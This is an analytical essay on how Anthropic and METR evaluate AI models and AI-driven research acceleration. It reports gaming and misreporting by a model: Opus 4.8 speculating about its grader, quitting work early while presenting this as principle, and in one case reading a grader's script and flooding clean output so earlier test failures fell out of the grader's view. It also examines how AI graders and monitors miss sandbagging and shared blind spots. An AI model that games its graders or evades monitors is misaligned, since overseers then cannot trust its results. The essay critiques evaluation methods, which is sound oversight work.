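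Anthropic was more concerned that, during training, Opus 4.8 increasingly speculated about how a grader would assess its work, even when nothing indicated that it was being graded. In one case, its instructions were to schedule a lesson to appear on a date that had already passed. The model reasoned that the grader's clock might show an earlier date and considered how to satisfy the grader, rather than asking the user about the date. Anthropic saw no clear cases of the final model writing out such reasoning, but its analysis of activations suggests that similar unwritten reasoning occurred in a small share of training episodes.

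The company concluded that the habit had not led to more unwanted behaviour, because Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models in training and in tests. But a model that mainly optimises for its grade would also behave well there, so the improvement is almost no evidence either way about whether Opus 4.8 was such a model.

### A model reviews the draft

Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic used as a reviewer, raised much the same objection. Anthropic calls this review an experimental source of extra assurance. It gave the model a near-final draft of the alignment section of the Opus 4.8 card, which covers deception, hidden aims and similar behaviour. Mythos Preview could read many of the company's internal Slack channels, including the vast majority of the discussion about the assessment, and could send other AI agents to look into particular points. Anthropic asked it to compare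 the draft with that discussion and look for misrepresentations and important omissions.

Mythos Preview judged the draft "broadly accurate and candid", reported no false statements or omissions in bad faith, and recommended three improvements. The most important was to be more careful in claiming that speculation about graders had no effect on behaviour, because no test in the assessment looked specifically for training-gaming. A model that games its training behaves well because good behaviour earns reward, and might behave differently where nothing is at stake. The second was to connect two pieces of evidence that Opus 4.8 sometimes stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle. The third was to confirm that a claim about transcripts from late in training was true of the released version.

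Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and agreed that it would ideally report better measurements of training-gaming. It published the assessment without those measurements and acknowledged the gap.

Mythos Preview's criticisms of the draft are more valuable than its approval. Anyone can check whether a test for training-gaming is missing without trusting the model that pointed it out. The approval is useful only if the model can detect a misleading draft, and how reliably it can do so is unknown. It could not have found a concern that staff discussed only in person or in a private channel. Its instructions also said that Anthropic wanted to be transparent, which might encourage a sycophantic model to agree. Anthropic could measure the detection rate with a positive control, by removing the description of a known problem from a copy of the draft and seeing how often the model notices.

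Such reviews can easily lose their independence. Without specific instructions, the model found information about its earlier review of the Opus 4.7 card and wrote a very similar one. Anthropic therefore asked it not to read or rely on discussion of previous reviews, and warned it where such discussion might appear. If Anthropic had not noticed the copying, the two favourable reviews would have looked like separate pieces of evidence, even though the second largely repeated the first.

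### Claude as a judge of Claude

Mythos Preview belongs to the same family as the model it was reviewing, and may have been biased in its favour. Anthropic tests for this bias by asking models to grade transcripts on a ten-point scale. It tells the grader that either Claude or another company's model wrote the transcript, and measures whether the grader is more lenient when told it was Claude. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable bias in any of four settings, while Opus 4.7 showed a small but statistically significant one. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, the bias of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was below 0.2 points. Haiku 4.5's was larger, and Sonnet 4.6's was in between.

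A small Claude model that was not one of the graders actually wrote every transcript. This design isolates the effect of the label, but it leaves out any tendency of a grader to recognise and favour its own style. It also cannot detect blind spots that Claude models share. Suppose a transcript contains a subtle deception and deserves 3 out of 10, but every Claude model misses the deception and gives the transcript 8. The score is the same under either label, so the measured bias is zero even though every grader's score is five points too high. Anthropic could look for such errors by having people, or models from other companies, grade a sample of the same transcripts.

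These shared blind spots matter wherever Claude models select which transcripts researchers read. To look for sandbagging, Anthropic had Mythos Preview grade 780 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities. A researcher then read the five transcripts that scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging or above 3 out of 10 for being concerning. In four, the model was weighing a difficult trade-off, and in the fifth it briefly wrote gibberish. Anthropic found no clear signs of deliberate sandbagging.

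This check, which Anthropic calls "lightweight", is good evidence against sandbagging that a model openly discusses in its reasoning. It is much weaker evidence against answers with natural-looking errors, like those that deceived the human team in the sandbagging game. People apparently did not read the other 775 transcripts for this check, so its result depends almost entirely on what Mythos Preview can detect. If they had read a random 300 of those and found nothing, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of about 1% on the share the grader missed.

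A model may also exploit a weakness in its judge. In one instance from Anthropic's monitoring, Opus 4.8 was working under an automated grader that read only the last 400 kilobytes of the record and prompted the model to continue whenever tests were failing. Opus 4.8 opened the grader's script and decided the grader was wrong to reject its solution. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and produced large amounts of clean output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view. Anthropic describes such behaviour as very rare. Still, a judge's error rate on ordinary transcripts is weak evidence of its error rate on transcripts that a model has arranged to get past it.

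### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing a measure of how much of its research and development Claude performs, based on ratings produced by Claude. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and organised them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. One instance of Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and another rated its level of automation.

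The levels come from a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI "collaborates" at AL3 by doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and "leads" at AL4 by completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

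The 26% figure is sensitive to where the rater draws the line between collaborating and leading, because so much of the work falls just below that line. Suppose Claude truly led 10% of the work and collaborated on another 80%. A rater that misclassified one in five of the collaborative tasks as led by Claude would report 26% (0.10 + 0.20 × 0.80). Using separate instances of Claude to investigate and to rate does not help if both apply the same generous definition of leading.

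The increase since February is harder to attribute to such a habit. If much of the work was already collaborative in February, the same rater would have reported far more than 1% then, so the trend is probably better evidence than the level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method, and would like other laboratories to publish comparable figures. As an easy first check, the staff who did a few hundred of the tasks could rate them without seeing Claude's answer, though their ratings would have biases too, probably different ones.

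Anthropic published figures on its monitoring at the same time. About 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any moment in August, and an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and passed about 50 of them to people. Without positive controls, such as known violations inserted into the traffic, a low rate of blocked actions could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses many violations.

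### A sound conclusion from inadequate evidence

Outside reviewers have also examined Anthropic's risk reports, which assess all of its models together. METR (2026) reviewed the section of the February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but did not think the report adequately supported it.

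Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its coarse answer options and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Such an error matters more in a small survey. With fewer than 20 respondents, as in the Opus 4.6 system card's survey, one answer is more than 5% of the result.

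METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. Evidence that emerged after the model's release persuaded it, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated research in an important field. METR's tests are the stronger evidence. The absence of public reports is only weakly reassuring, because a company that had automated its research might well keep quiet about it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, and published a second review to cover the expected changes.

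METR also objected that the report considered only full automation. AI could contribute to the same danger by greatly speeding up research while people remained involved. METR's own work later that year gave this objection considerable support.

### One number, two versions

By August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this public statement with the private version of the same risk report, which METR read. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

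Anthropic's public wording matched its best guess, so it was not false. But an estimate of 1.97 is almost no evidence about whether the true figure is above or below 2. If the uncertainty is similar to the range of 1.3 to 3 that METR later gave for a similar quantity, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is close to half. Publishing that probability would have avoided the problem. The Opus 5.5 system card, released in September, gave the speed-up as at least 1.5, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A speed-up of 1.9 fits both "not yet 2" and "at least 1.5", but the two descriptions leave quite different impressions.

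In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This narrow disagreement about the threshold still matters, because a threshold is useful only if it triggers a response before the danger arrives.

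### Evidence that only the reviewer can see

On the same day, METR published a longer investigation, for which Anthropic had provided internal data and about 15 staff interviews. METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration, with significant uncertainty, to the use of AI in research. Staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assistance rather than from AI working alone, a possibility the February risk report had left out.

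METR used several sources of unequal strength. The clearest is a benchmark index, on which Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Surveys and interviews were also consistent with a doubling of speed, but METR found them difficult to interpret, and its earlier trial had shown that developers can badly misjudge AI's effect on their own work. Staff may also know the benchmark results when they answer, so their agreement with the index may not be independent confirmation. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is rightly wider than the index's interval, which does not account for doubts about whether the index measures the right thing.

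Thezvi notes that including recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, to about 1.9. An outsider with access only to the public models would have underestimated the acceleration.

Readers cannot check most of this. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

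To outsiders, METR's verdict is therefore expert judgement, and it deserves more weight the less likely METR would have been to reach it if Anthropic were not accelerating. The verdict is more credible because METR does not object to everything: in both of its reviews, it agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low. According to thezvi, METR's team had also not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not just finding what it had looked for. But Anthropic controlled which evidence the public saw, and it withheld some information even from METR because it was too sensitive.

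ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made the work harder for others to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster and worsen the risks that worried METR. This is a reasonable argument for keeping details from competitors, but a weaker one for keeping them from a second reviewer bound by the same terms as METR, who could tell the public whether the redacted evidence supports METR's reading.

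McCandlish also said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed and of where it stands against its safety policy. That analysis and METR's draw on the same internal data, so agreement between them would not be fully independent confirmation.
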